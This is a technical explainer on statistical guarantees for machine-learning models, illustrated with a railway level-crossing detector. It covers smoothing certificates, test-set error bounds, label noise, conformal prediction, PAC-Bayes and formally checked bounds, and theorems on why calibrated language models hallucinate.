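| $\sigma$ | Ordinary accuracy of $g$ | Radius ($L_2$) | Certified accuracy at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

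These figures date from 2019, when smoothing was the only certified method shown to work on full-size ImageNet images. They illustrate the tradeoff in adding noise rather than the best that smoothing can now achieve. More noise gives larger radii but obscures more of the image. The network also has to train on noisy images, because otherwise it would first process them during the vote.

Each certificate took 110 seconds, during which the crossing camera would take 1,100 pictures. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, longer than the 0.1 seconds between pictures. Newer hardware would reduce both times, but each certificate would still require 100,000 runs of the network.

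### High-resolution images

The formula for $R$ does not contain the number of pixels, so a radius of 1.9 may seem less impressive for a larger image, but Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise. If each pixel becomes a block of 4 × 4 pixels, averaging over the block reduces the noise to a quarter, so the network can handle a $\sigma$ four times as large. The certified radius then grows fourfold, as does the $L_2$ size of any given change to the picture.

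This keeps the guarantee about equally strong for changes to the scene, but it does not help against small changes to every pixel. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 input values, so changing each by $\varepsilon$ changes the picture by $\varepsilon\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx388\,\varepsilon$ in the $L_2$ norm. To cover a barely visible change of 2/255 in every value, the radius has to be about 3.04. At a radius of 3, certified accuracy was only 12 per cent.

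On the grey crossing photograph of 600,000 pixels, a radius of 1.9 covers turning any three pixels from black to white. But it covers a change in overall brightness only up to 0.0025, which is far less than a passing cloud would cause.

### Attackers do not sample at random

The main objection to probabilistic robustness is that an attacker can search for changes that cause failure, however rare they are. For the 100 × 100 image, suppose the linear bound is exact and independent noise changes each pixel by up to 0.02. By Hoeffding's inequality, the failure probability is below $10^{-540}$. Yet an attacker who knows the coefficients can find, in a single calculation, a change of 0.011 per pixel that lowers the margin from 1 to −0.1 and changes the prediction. Webb and colleagues treated any probability below about $10^{-109}$ as zero in one experiment, and with that setting their method would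 report no failures here.

Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are when there is an effective attacker. But they reply that in many applications failures arise by chance, and that a network large enough to be useful is unlikely to be perfectly robust. A verifier then returns the same result for a network that fails at one point in a billion as for one that fails at one point in ten. Li, Song and Li make the same argument about compressed networks. A compressed network that deviates from the original on 0.5 per cent of inputs fails the strict test, as does one that deviates on 10 per cent.

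This reply gives a convincing reason to measure failure probabilities, and for some models it may be enough. The stopping-distance network gets its inputs from the railway's own instruments, so random measurement error is a reasonable description of what can go wrong, at least if nobody can tamper with the instruments. It is a less complete description for a camera beside a public road, because anyone can put something in front of the camera.

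Even without an attacker, the bound holds only if the noise is as random as the calculation assumes. A scratch on a lens, for example, stays the same in every picture. If one scratch pattern in 10,000 hides people from the network, a railway with 10,000 scratched cameras should expect one of them to miss people all day.

Smoothing addresses the objection more directly, since an attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot change the vote of $g$. The railway sees only the altered picture, but it can certify a radius around that picture. If the radius is 1.9 and the attacker changed the original by less than that, the original lies within the radius, so $g$ gives both pictures the same class.

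The attacker can still make a larger change, or force the program to abstain. In the worked example, a change of 1.8 could reduce the share of "person" answers from over 99.99 per cent to about 58 per cent, which is still a majority but too small for the program to give an answer from a vote of 100 copies. Cohen and colleagues point out this weakness and suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the majority stays clear. The railway could also treat every abstention as a possible person. The attacker could then stop trains by altering the picture, but could not hide a person with a change inside the certified radius, except in the rare cases where the sampling went wrong.

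## Bounding the error rate from a sample of cases

To learn how often the level-crossing model errs in use, the railway has to collect cases from the operational distribution and infer the error rate from them.

### Counting errors on fresh cases

Suppose engineers test a finished model on $m$ photographs that played no part in its training, and count $k$ errors. If the true error rate is $p$ and the photographs are independent draws from the operational distribution, each test is like tossing a coin that lands on "error" with probability $p$. The probability of $k$ or fewer errors is

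$$\mathrm{Bin}(m,k,p)=\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}p^j(1-p)^{m-j}$$

The exact binomial bound is the largest error rate $p$ for which the probability of seeing no more errors than were observed is at least $\delta$. If the true rate were higher than this bound, so few errors would occur with probability below $\delta$. The bound is therefore lower than the true rate for at most a fraction $\delta$ of the samples that the engineers might have drawn.

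Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound that is easier to calculate:

$$p\ \le\ \frac km+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With $\delta=0.05$, the square root equals 0.01 when $m$ is about 15,000, so that many photographs give 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is at most one percentage point above the observed one. Halving that margin takes four times as many photographs.

The exact bound is much tighter than Hoeffding's when errors are rare. If the model errs on 150 of 15,000 photographs, Hoeffding's bound is 2 per cent and the exact bound is about 1.14 per cent. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends the exact calculation over the common shortcut of taking the observed error rate plus or minus two standard deviations. When a model makes no errors on the test, the shortcut gives an interval of width zero, even though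 the true error rate may be above zero.

Both bounds hold for any model and any distribution, but the engineers must fix the model before they see the test results. If they test ten models and keep the best, they can use $\delta/10$ for each, so that all ten bounds hold together with 95 per cent confidence. They then need about 26,500 photographs to get the same margin.

Independence is the only assumption in this framework that Langford considers impossible to verify. A camera that takes ten photographs a second produces 15,000 in 25 minutes, and nearly all of them may show the same empty track in the same weather. The railway should instead draw photographs at random from a whole year of recordings. Even then, the bound applies to next year only if the operational distribution stays the same.

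### The cost of showing a very low failure rate

If a model makes no errors in $m$ tests, the exact upper bound on its error rate at confidence $1-\delta$ is $1-\delta^{1/m}$, as it was for noisy copies of one photograph. This is at most $\ln(1/\delta)/m$, or about $3/m$ at 95 per cent confidence. If a model has no misses on 300 photographs of different people, its miss rate is below 1 per cent at that confidence. Showing that a robot that handles goods meets a threshold of $10^{-4}$ failures per item requires about 30,000 items without a failure, which is feasible for a warehouse.

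The same calculation applies to failures per hour if they occur at a constant rate. To show a rate below $10^{-9}$ per hour with 95 per cent confidence, a system has to run for about 3 billion hours (342,000 years) without failing. A thousand copies running at once would still need 342 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a slightly different requirement, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission. A system that barely meets it runs for about $10^{10}$ hours on average before it fails. Running 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and a single failure is too little evidence for a reliable conclusion.

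Such requirements can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that at $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one failure in 30 years. That probability implies that the fleet flies about 100 million hours in total, only a thirtieth of the hours needed to confirm the rate. They also mention a processor for urban trains that had to fail less than once in $10^{12}$ hours.

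Repairing each fault that a test exposes and extrapolating the improvement may not shorten the test enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a simple model of this improvement to one program. Under this model, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing tends to first find the faults that cause failures most often, so later faults take longer to find and repairing them improves the program less.

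The railway could also use two detectors. If each misses one person in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both miss only one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. A person in a dark coat at dusk, for example, is hard for any camera model to detect. The railway could measure how often both detectors fail together, but confirming a very low rate would take as long as testing the combined system.

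Evidence about how a system was developed gives only limited assurance that it is reliable. Suppose ten similar projects all met their requirement, and nothing else is known about the method's success rate. Littlewood and Strigini's formula $(n+1)/(n+2)$, with $n = 10$, then gives the next project an 11/12 probability of success. They also calculate that an observer who starts with no useful knowledge and sees $t$ hours without a failure should give even odds that the next $t$ hours will pass without one. An observer who wants even odds for a million hours after a failure-free test of 1,000 hours must have been nearly that confident before the test.

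A system that receives few inputs is easier to test if engineers can run the tests faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing to show that it meets the same requirement. Testers also have to know whether each answer is right. Engineers could run the stopping-distance network millions of times in an afternoon, but someone would have to stop a train to measure the correct answer for each case.

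For most safety-critical models, a test can therefore support a claim of a moderate failure rate but not an extremely low one. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the strictest safety level, even though, according to another part, such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Butler and Finelli see two unappealing options, which are to accept a requirement moderate enough to test or to give up on confirming the requirement by experiment.

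### Wrong labels in the test set

Even a moderate error rate is hard to measure if the test labels are unreliable. *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Romano, 2023) cites an estimate that 6 per cent of ImageNet's labels are wrong, and many models have error rates of that size or lower.

Suppose the crossing model has a true error rate $e$, and chance flips each test label with probability $\nu$. The model disagrees with the record when exactly one of the two is wrong:

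$$\tilde e=e(1-\nu)+(1-e)\nu$$

With $e=0.01$ and $\nu=0.02$, the observed error rate is 0.0098 + 0.0198 = 2.96 per cent, nearly three times the true one. Solving for $e$ gives the correction

$$e=\frac{\tilde e-\nu}{1-2\nu}$$

and here it returns (0.0296 − 0.02)/0.96 = 1 per cent.

The correction assumes that there are two classes, that $\nu$ is known, and that labels are equally likely to be wrong whether or not the model is right. An error in $\nu$ shifts the calculated error rate by almost the same amount in the opposite direction, so overestimating the noise makes the model look better than it is. If the railway believed the flip rate was 2.5 per cent, it would calculate a true error rate of about 0.5 per cent, but if it believed the flip rate was 1.5 per cent, it would calculate about 1.5 per cent.

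Suppose the observed rate comes from 444 disagreements in 15,000 photographs, and experts estimated the flip rate $\nu$ by rechecking 500 labels and finding 10 wrong. With 95 per cent confidence each, the disagreement rate is at most 3.2 per cent and the flip rate is at least 1.1 per cent. With these values, the formula limits the true error rate to about 2.2 per cent, with a combined confidence of at least 90 per cent. The railway would have to recheck many more labels to bring this limit much closer to 1 per cent.

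A larger sample does not help if annotators and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose both rates are as before, but half of the model's errors fall on photographs whose labels are also wrong, because the same dark coats mislead both. The model then disagrees with correct labels on 0.5 per cent of photographs and with wrong ones on 1.5 per cent. The observed rate is therefore 2 per cent, and the correction gives an error rate of zero when the true rate is 1 per cent.

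Experts should examine the 444 disagreements and also a random sample of the photographs on which the model and the record agree. Examining only the disagreements would be almost enough if the model's mistakes were independent of the record's, since both would then be wrong on only about three photographs in 15,000. But if the mistakes aren't independent, the railway will overlook the cases that matter most here, the people whom both missed.

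### Conformal prediction

An error rate describes a model's performance over many inputs. Conformal prediction uses a similar sample to turn each individual prediction into a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that keeps training and calibration data apart. For the stopping-distance network, with a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, it works as follows.

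1. Train the network on part of the data and keep $n$ other cases for calibration.
2. For each calibration case, calculate the score $s_i=|y_i-h(x_i)|$, the distance between the measured and the estimated value.
3. Sort the scores and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new train $x$, give the interval from $h(x)-\hat q$ to $h(x)+\hat q$.

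With 999 calibration cases and a miss rate of 5 per cent, $k$ is 0.95 × 1,000 = 950. If the 950th smallest score is 18 metres and the network estimates 620 metres for a new train, the interval runs from 602 to 638 metres.

The proof compares the new train's unknown score with the 999 calibration scores. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely, and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is at most the 950th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is 950 or lower. This has probability 950/1,000, so the interval contains the true stopping distance with probability 95 per cent.

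The argument holds for any network and any shape of distribution. A poor network still gets 95 per cent coverage, but its intervals are wide. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, the formula for $k$ gives a position beyond the end of the list of scores, and the interval becomes infinite.

For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to a label. Suppose the 950th smallest score for the crossing model is 0.8. The prediction set then contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model assigns "person" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph, the set is {person}, but if it assigns 0.6, the set contains both answers. The controller could slow the train whenever the set contains "person". Generated text has too many possible answers to list, so conformal methods need further changes to handle it.

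The 95 per cent coverage is an average over calibration samples as well as new cases. The long-run coverage from a single sample of 999 is typically within about 1.4 percentage points of 95 per cent, and it is below 95 per cent for almost half of such samples. If the railway wants 95 per cent confidence that its own threshold covers at least 95 per cent of future cases, it should use the 961st smallest score. That rank comes from the binomial formula, because the number of calibration scores below any fixed threshold is a binomial count.

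### Coverage for one input

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all possible inputs. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. A method with 95 per cent marginal coverage might be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as it is right often enough for older patients.

If only 1 per cent of photographs at a level crossing contain a person, the set {no person} covers the correct answer 99 per cent of the time but misses every person, which could be disastrous. The railway can fix this by calibrating on 999 photographs that all contain a person. The threshold then ensures that the set includes "person" for at least 95 per cent of future photographs with a person in them. The railway can also calibrate separately for day and night if it has enough photographs of each.

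Separate calibration needs groups that someone has defined in advance. Conditional coverage is much stronger, because it requires 95 per cent coverage for every individual input $x$:

$$P\big(y\in C(x)\mid x\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that, for numerical answers, no useful method can guarantee a chosen error rate at each individual input under every distribution. When the inputs vary continuously, a method with this guarantee must produce prediction intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input.

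A finite sample almost never contains the exact input in question. Two worlds could be identical except for trains within a very narrow range of speeds, which stop in 600 metres in one world and 6,000 in the other. If the range is narrow enough, a sample from either world will almost certainly contain no such train, so a method can't use it to tell the worlds apart. A method that works in both worlds therefore has to cover both distances. Since the second distance could be any number, the method has to give an unlimited interval.

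Real stopping distances do not jump like that, and methods that assume a smooth relationship can approach conditional coverage as the data grow, but an engineer then has to defend the assumption that the relationship is smooth. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes similar impossibility results for the conditional mean and median, so estimating those instead of intervals does not avoid the problem.

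Barber and colleagues also tried a weaker requirement, coverage within every group that makes up at least a share $\gamma$ of the population, whether or not anyone has identified the group. Marginal coverage of $1-\alpha\gamma$ is enough. A method that misses at most 0.5 per cent of all patients misses at most 5 per cent of any group that makes up 10 per cent of them, even if every miss falls in that group. With 999 calibration cases, this means using the 995th smallest score instead of the 950th, so the intervals can become very wide. Their main theorem shows that no method can do substantially better for arbitrary groups. Better results are possible if the engineer limits the groups, for example to patients who are similar to one another.

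### Noisy calibration labels

Calibration with noisy labels guarantees coverage of the recorded label, which may be wrong. Let $F(q)$ be the share of correct labels with a score of at most $q$, and $\tilde F(q)$ the same share for recorded labels. According to *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026), the guarantee carries over to the correct labels if $F(\hat q)\ge\tilde F(\hat q)$, where $\hat q$ is the chosen threshold.

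Random mistakes usually satisfy this condition. Suppose 20 of the 999 calibration labels are wrong and the model gives these labels low probabilities, so that their scores are among the highest. The 950 scores up to the threshold then all come from the 979 correctly labelled cases. As a result, the sets are larger than necessary and cover the correct answer about 97 per cent of the time, which is above the 95 per cent target.

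In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated prediction sets on CIFAR-10H with the labels of a single annotator, who differed from the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5 per cent of images. With a coverage target of 90 per cent, the sets contained the majority's label about 93 per cent of the time. The paper also proves that, for certain scores, coverage stays at or above the target when labels change uniformly at random, if the classifier ranks the classes in the right order.

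Other kinds of noise reduce coverage. In one of Einbinder and colleagues' simulations, the mistakes moved cases from the rarest class to the most common one, and coverage fell below the target. They note that this can happen in medicine, where annotators may record a rare abnormality as normal. A similar problem arises when annotators overlook people at a crossing. Suppose 999 dusk photographs include 60 in which both the annotators and the model missed a person. The wrong label "no person" gets a low score in all 60, so these photographs lower the threshold. The sets contain the recorded label for 950 photographs, but that label is wrong in 60 of them, so the sets contain the correct answer for only 890, or 89 per cent.

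Einbinder and colleagues argue that users should generally feel safe with noisy labels, because harmful noise is rare outside adversarial settings. But they also prove that any noise that changes some labels will worsen coverage for some score function. The later version by Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024) has a more cautious title, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction*. Caution seems right for the crossing, because annotators and models find many of the same photographs difficult.

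If the total amount of noise is known, subtracting it from the target miss rate works for any pattern of noise. Suppose at most 2 per cent of labels are wrong, and the railway calibrates for a miss rate of 3 per cent by using the 970th smallest score. The set for a new photograph omits the label that an annotator would record at most 3 per cent of the time, and that label is wrong at most 2 per cent of the time, so the set misses the correct answer at most 5 per cent of the time. The 2022 paper gives a rule of this type, although its printed formula adds the noise to the miss rate where the argument requires subtracting it. The adjustment makes the sets even larger when the noise is harmless, and it cannot help with the dusk photographs, where 6 per cent of the labels are wrong and the target is 5.

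More information about the noise allows smaller sets. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) assumes that a known share $\epsilon$ of labels has been replaced by labels drawn uniformly at random. The recorded scores are then a mixture,

$$\tilde F(q)=(1-\epsilon)F(q)+\epsilon F_r(q)$$

where $F_r(q)$ is the share of random labels with a score of at most $q$. Engineers can calculate $F_r$ from the model's outputs without knowing any correct labels, and then choose the $q$ at which $F(q)=0.95$. With two classes, half of the random replacements happen to be correct, so a 2 per cent flip rate means $\epsilon=0.04$. If the sets contain 52 per cent of all possible labels on average, $\tilde F(q)$ should be 0.96 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.52 = 0.933. The railway would use roughly the 933rd score instead of the 950th, plus a small margin for sampling error.

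The noise estimate again has to be accurate. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) tested inaccurate estimates and found that underestimating the noise made the intervals wider than necessary, while overestimating it made them too narrow. Overestimating the noise is therefore the dangerous mistake, as it is with the corrected error rate.

Other researchers relax some of these assumptions. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, calculate how much the noise raises or lowers coverage under several models of how mistakes arise, and adjust the calibration to match. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) updates the threshold as cases arrive. Its coverage error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ as the number of cases $T$ grows, but the method still needs uniform noise at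 a known rate. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels*, use extra information available for the collected data but not for new cases. At the crossing, this might be the name of the annotator who labelled each photograph.

### Bounds from the training data

All these methods set aside cases that could have improved the model. Other bounds from learning theory use the training data instead. Training error is normally lower than the error on new cases, because the training procedure chose the model for its performance on the training cases. The bound therefore has to allow for the number of models the procedure could have chosen.

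For ten candidates, dividing $\delta$ by ten was enough. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to infinitely many candidates. Before seeing the data, the engineers choose a probability distribution $P$ over networks, called the prior. Training produces another distribution $Q$, and the model makes each prediction with a network drawn at random from $Q$. Let $\hat R(Q)$ be its average error on the $n$ training cases and $R(Q)$ its average error on new ones. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every $Q$ at once:

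$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}}{n}$$

On the left, $\mathrm{kl}(a\|b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ measures how far apart two error rates are. On the right, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. If both distributions are Gaussians with standard deviation $s$ in every weight, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ equals the squared distance between their centres divided by $2s^2$. A network that stays accurate when a lot of random noise is added to its weights can have a large $s$, and so gets a better bound.

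With 50,000 training photographs, an average training error of 2 per cent, and a $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ of 2,500, the bound on the true error would be about 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ were 200,000, the bound would be 98 per cent. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because it excludes almost nothing. Keeping the divergence small is the main difficulty for models with millions of weights. Engineers can use part of the data to choose a good prior, as long as they evaluate the bound on the rest.

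By comparison, 200 errors on 10,000 fresh photographs give an exact binomial bound of about 2.25 per cent. An engineer who can hold out a test set will usually get a much better guarantee from it than from a PAC-Bayes bound. These bounds are more useful when labelled cases are scarce, or as a guide to training, since an algorithm can minimise the bound directly.

Under the inequality, memorising the annotators' random mistakes also weakens the guarantee, even though it lowers the training error. If chance flips 2 per cent of labels, no model can disagree with fewer than 2 per cent of new records on average. If $Q$ nevertheless fits all 50,000 training records exactly, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ must be at least about 1,000 for the bound to be true.

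### Machine-checked proofs of the bounds

The proofs of these bounds can be long, and a small mistake in a step or a constant would invalidate every guarantee that relies on it. Some researchers therefore write the proofs in a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step. MLCert, a system built in the proof assistant Coq, contains bounds checked this way for practical learning procedures, including ones that train neural networks.

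Sonoda (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, presents a more recent proof in Lean 4, another proof assistant. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. If each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the models output +1 or −1, it is

$$\mathfrak R=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big]$$

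A class that contains only one model has complexity 0, and a class that can fit every possible labelling has complexity 1. Averaged over possible samples, it gives a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every model in the class:

$$R(h)\ \le\ \hat R(h)+\mathfrak R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a network architecture that can fit any labels, this bound exceeds 1, so it is useless even if the proof has been carefully checked. The Lean work applies its general theorem to linear predictors with limits on their weights. It also includes Dudley's bound, which calculates the complexity from covering numbers like those in Paleka and Sanyal's theorem.

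A theorem of this kind is about the learning procedure, whereas a verifier's proof is about one network with fixed weights. If the railway drew a misleading sample, the bound could be false for its network even though the theorem is true.

The checked proof also assumes that the samples were independent and the labels correct. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but it has no access to the camera and cannot confirm that they are true. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software in 1993. They expected better techniques to greatly reduce errors in proofs, but thought the possible mismatch between the formal description and the real world was a more fundamental problem.

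## Stating and checking guarantees for language models

A language model is a network that takes a text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It produces an answer by choosing one token after another. Suppose the railway uses one to answer engineers' questions about its equipment. Nobody can list the questions in advance, most of them have several acceptable answers, and a fluent answer can be false. Some properties of an answer are still easy to guarantee, because an ordinary program can check them.

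### Properties that a program can check

If every answer must consist of a signal number and an inspection date, a program can block each token that would break this pattern. Every finished answer then has the right format, whatever the model's weights are. But "signal 412, 12 March" has the right format whether or not anyone inspected signal 412 on that day. If the railway keeps a database of inspections, the program can also reject answers that disagree with it. This guarantees agreement with the database, including any wrong entries.

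Mathematical proofs allow a stronger check. The proof assistant Lean accepts a model's proof only if every step follows, so an unreliable model can still produce reliable theorems. The model's error rate affects only how often it finds a proof. The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal extends this use of a separate checker to systems that act in the world. Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to make sure that the statement is the one they wanted. The sorting contract needed its second clause for the same reason.

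No such program exists for truth or harmlessness in general. Most statements about the world can't be checked against a complete database, and harmlessness depends on facts outside the text. For example, instructions for cutting the power to a signal are equally useful to a maintenance engineer and a saboteur, and a program with only the text as input cannot determine which of them is asking.

### Compact proofs of accuracy

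When a task has finitely many inputs and a defined correct answer for each, engineers can prove how accurate the model itself is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the task of returning the largest of a few numbers. Four numbers between 0 and 63 allow 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, which is few enough to run the model on all of them and prove its exact accuracy. With 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁶ inputs, too many to try.

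A compact proof saves work by using an explanation of how the model computes its answer. These models give most weight to the largest number in the list and copy it to the output. A proof can therefore group the inputs by a few features, such as the largest number and the runner-up, and bound the worst case in each group. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on models from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was the many small errors that no explanation covered. A proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the harmful direction.

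Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, extended the method to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. This task has only 14,400 possible inputs, so the method is still far from being applicable to a model that answers questions in English. It also needs a definition of the right answer, which the railway has for a list of numbers but not for most of its engineers' questions.

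### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a limit on how truthful some models can be. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from any rule, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday.

The theorem also concerns calibration. If a model is calibrated, all the statements to which it gives the same probability appear, as a group, as often in its output as in the source of its training text.

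1. The share of training statements that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next statement from the same source will be new. If 20 per cent of the training statements occur once, about one in five further statements will be new.
2. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about this much probability. If it gave them none, the statements with probability zero would turn up a fifth of the time.
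3. The training data do not reveal which unseen statements are true, and the false ones far outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of this probability therefore falls on false statements.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is

$$g(H)\ \ge\ \widehat{MF}-\mathrm{Mis}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $g(H)$ is the share of the model's statements that are false, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of the $n$ training statements that occur exactly once. $\mathrm{Mis}$ measures how far the model is from calibration, and $e^{-s}$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones.

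Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact, that documents are drawn independently from a fixed source, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They also assume that the training text contains no errors. These falsehoods therefore come from facts missing from the data rather than from noise, and cleaning the data would not remove them.

The theorem does not cover facts that appear repeatedly or follow a rule. A model can learn arithmetic from examples, so there is no statistical reason for it to get new sums wrong. Kalai and Vempala make the same point about references to publications, which usually appear in many places. Models have invented references, but the theorem does not imply that they must.

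Later evidence fits this. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, researchers in Switzerland and Germany tested models on 950 opening questions, each with two follow-ups, in law, research, medicine and programming. On the research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference errors from 38.6 to 7 per cent. The rate at which the source failed to support the claim fell from 83.9 per cent but was still 29.5 per cent. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a later analysis, not peer-reviewed, in which newer models almost never cited nonexistent sources. A program can look up whether a source exists, but someone has to read the source to check that it supports a claim.

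### From generating text to judging it

The first bound is weak for some familiar facts. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so at 99 per cent confidence the third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a better bound for such cases, and also allows for prompts and for answers such as "I don't know". It starts from the simpler problem of judging whether a given text is valid.

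Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of valid texts and $\mathcal E$ the set of errors. Any language model can serve as a judge if we accept a text whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. We test this judge on a mixture in which half the texts come from the training source and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. If $e_J$ is the judge's error rate, the model generates errors at a rate of at least

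$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ 2e_J-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-m$$

where $m$ is the difference between how often the model produces accepted texts and how often they occur in the training source. The proof is short.

1. Twice the judge's error rate equals the probability that it rejects a text from the training source, plus the share of all errors that it accepts.
2. The model gives each accepted error a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. It therefore generates accepted errors at least as often as their share of $\mathcal E$.
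3. The model generates rejected texts about as often as they occur in the training source, with a difference of $m$. At most $|\mathcal V|$ of these texts are valid, each with a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$. The other rejected texts that it generates are errors.
4. Adding the two kinds of error gives the bound.

Training tends to make $m$ small, because if the accepted texts had too little total probability, scaling up their probabilities would reduce the training loss. This reasoning applies to base models, which have learned only to predict text. Further training often aims at helpful or correct answers instead, and GPT-4 was less well calibrated after such training than before.

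For arbitrary facts with one right answer per question, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that holds with probability at least 99 per cent:

$$\mathrm{err}\ \ge\ \mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|\mathcal E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-m$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples, $\mathrm{sr}$ is the number of questions answered exactly once in training divided by $N$, and $|\mathcal E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. Their illustration is that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The full formula gives less. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, ten million examples give a bound of about 15 per cent, and with 100,000 examples the correction terms exceed 20 per cent, so the bound is vacuous.

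*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship in controlled simulations. The rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6 per cent of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved the rate of false statements. This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound falls as miscalibration grows.

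### The reply that a model may abstain

Neither theorem implies that every model must state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This system never states a falsehood, but it is not calibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also concludes that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain when uncertain.

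Giving up calibration does not prevent false statements if the model still states facts it has not seen. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use "innovation" to mean the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's statements are birthdays of people whose birthdays it has never seen. Each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on average nearly all of that 10 per cent is false. This calculation does not depend on the size of the training set, so more data help only if the model then states unseen facts less often.

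The result depends on the assumption that unseen statements follow no pattern. Das and Srivastava also mention a theorem by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in which a program given only valid strings from an unknown language can eventually generate new strings that are all valid. The railway's model can likewise calculate a new stopping distance from a formula, but it cannot work out the date of an inspection that nobody recorded.

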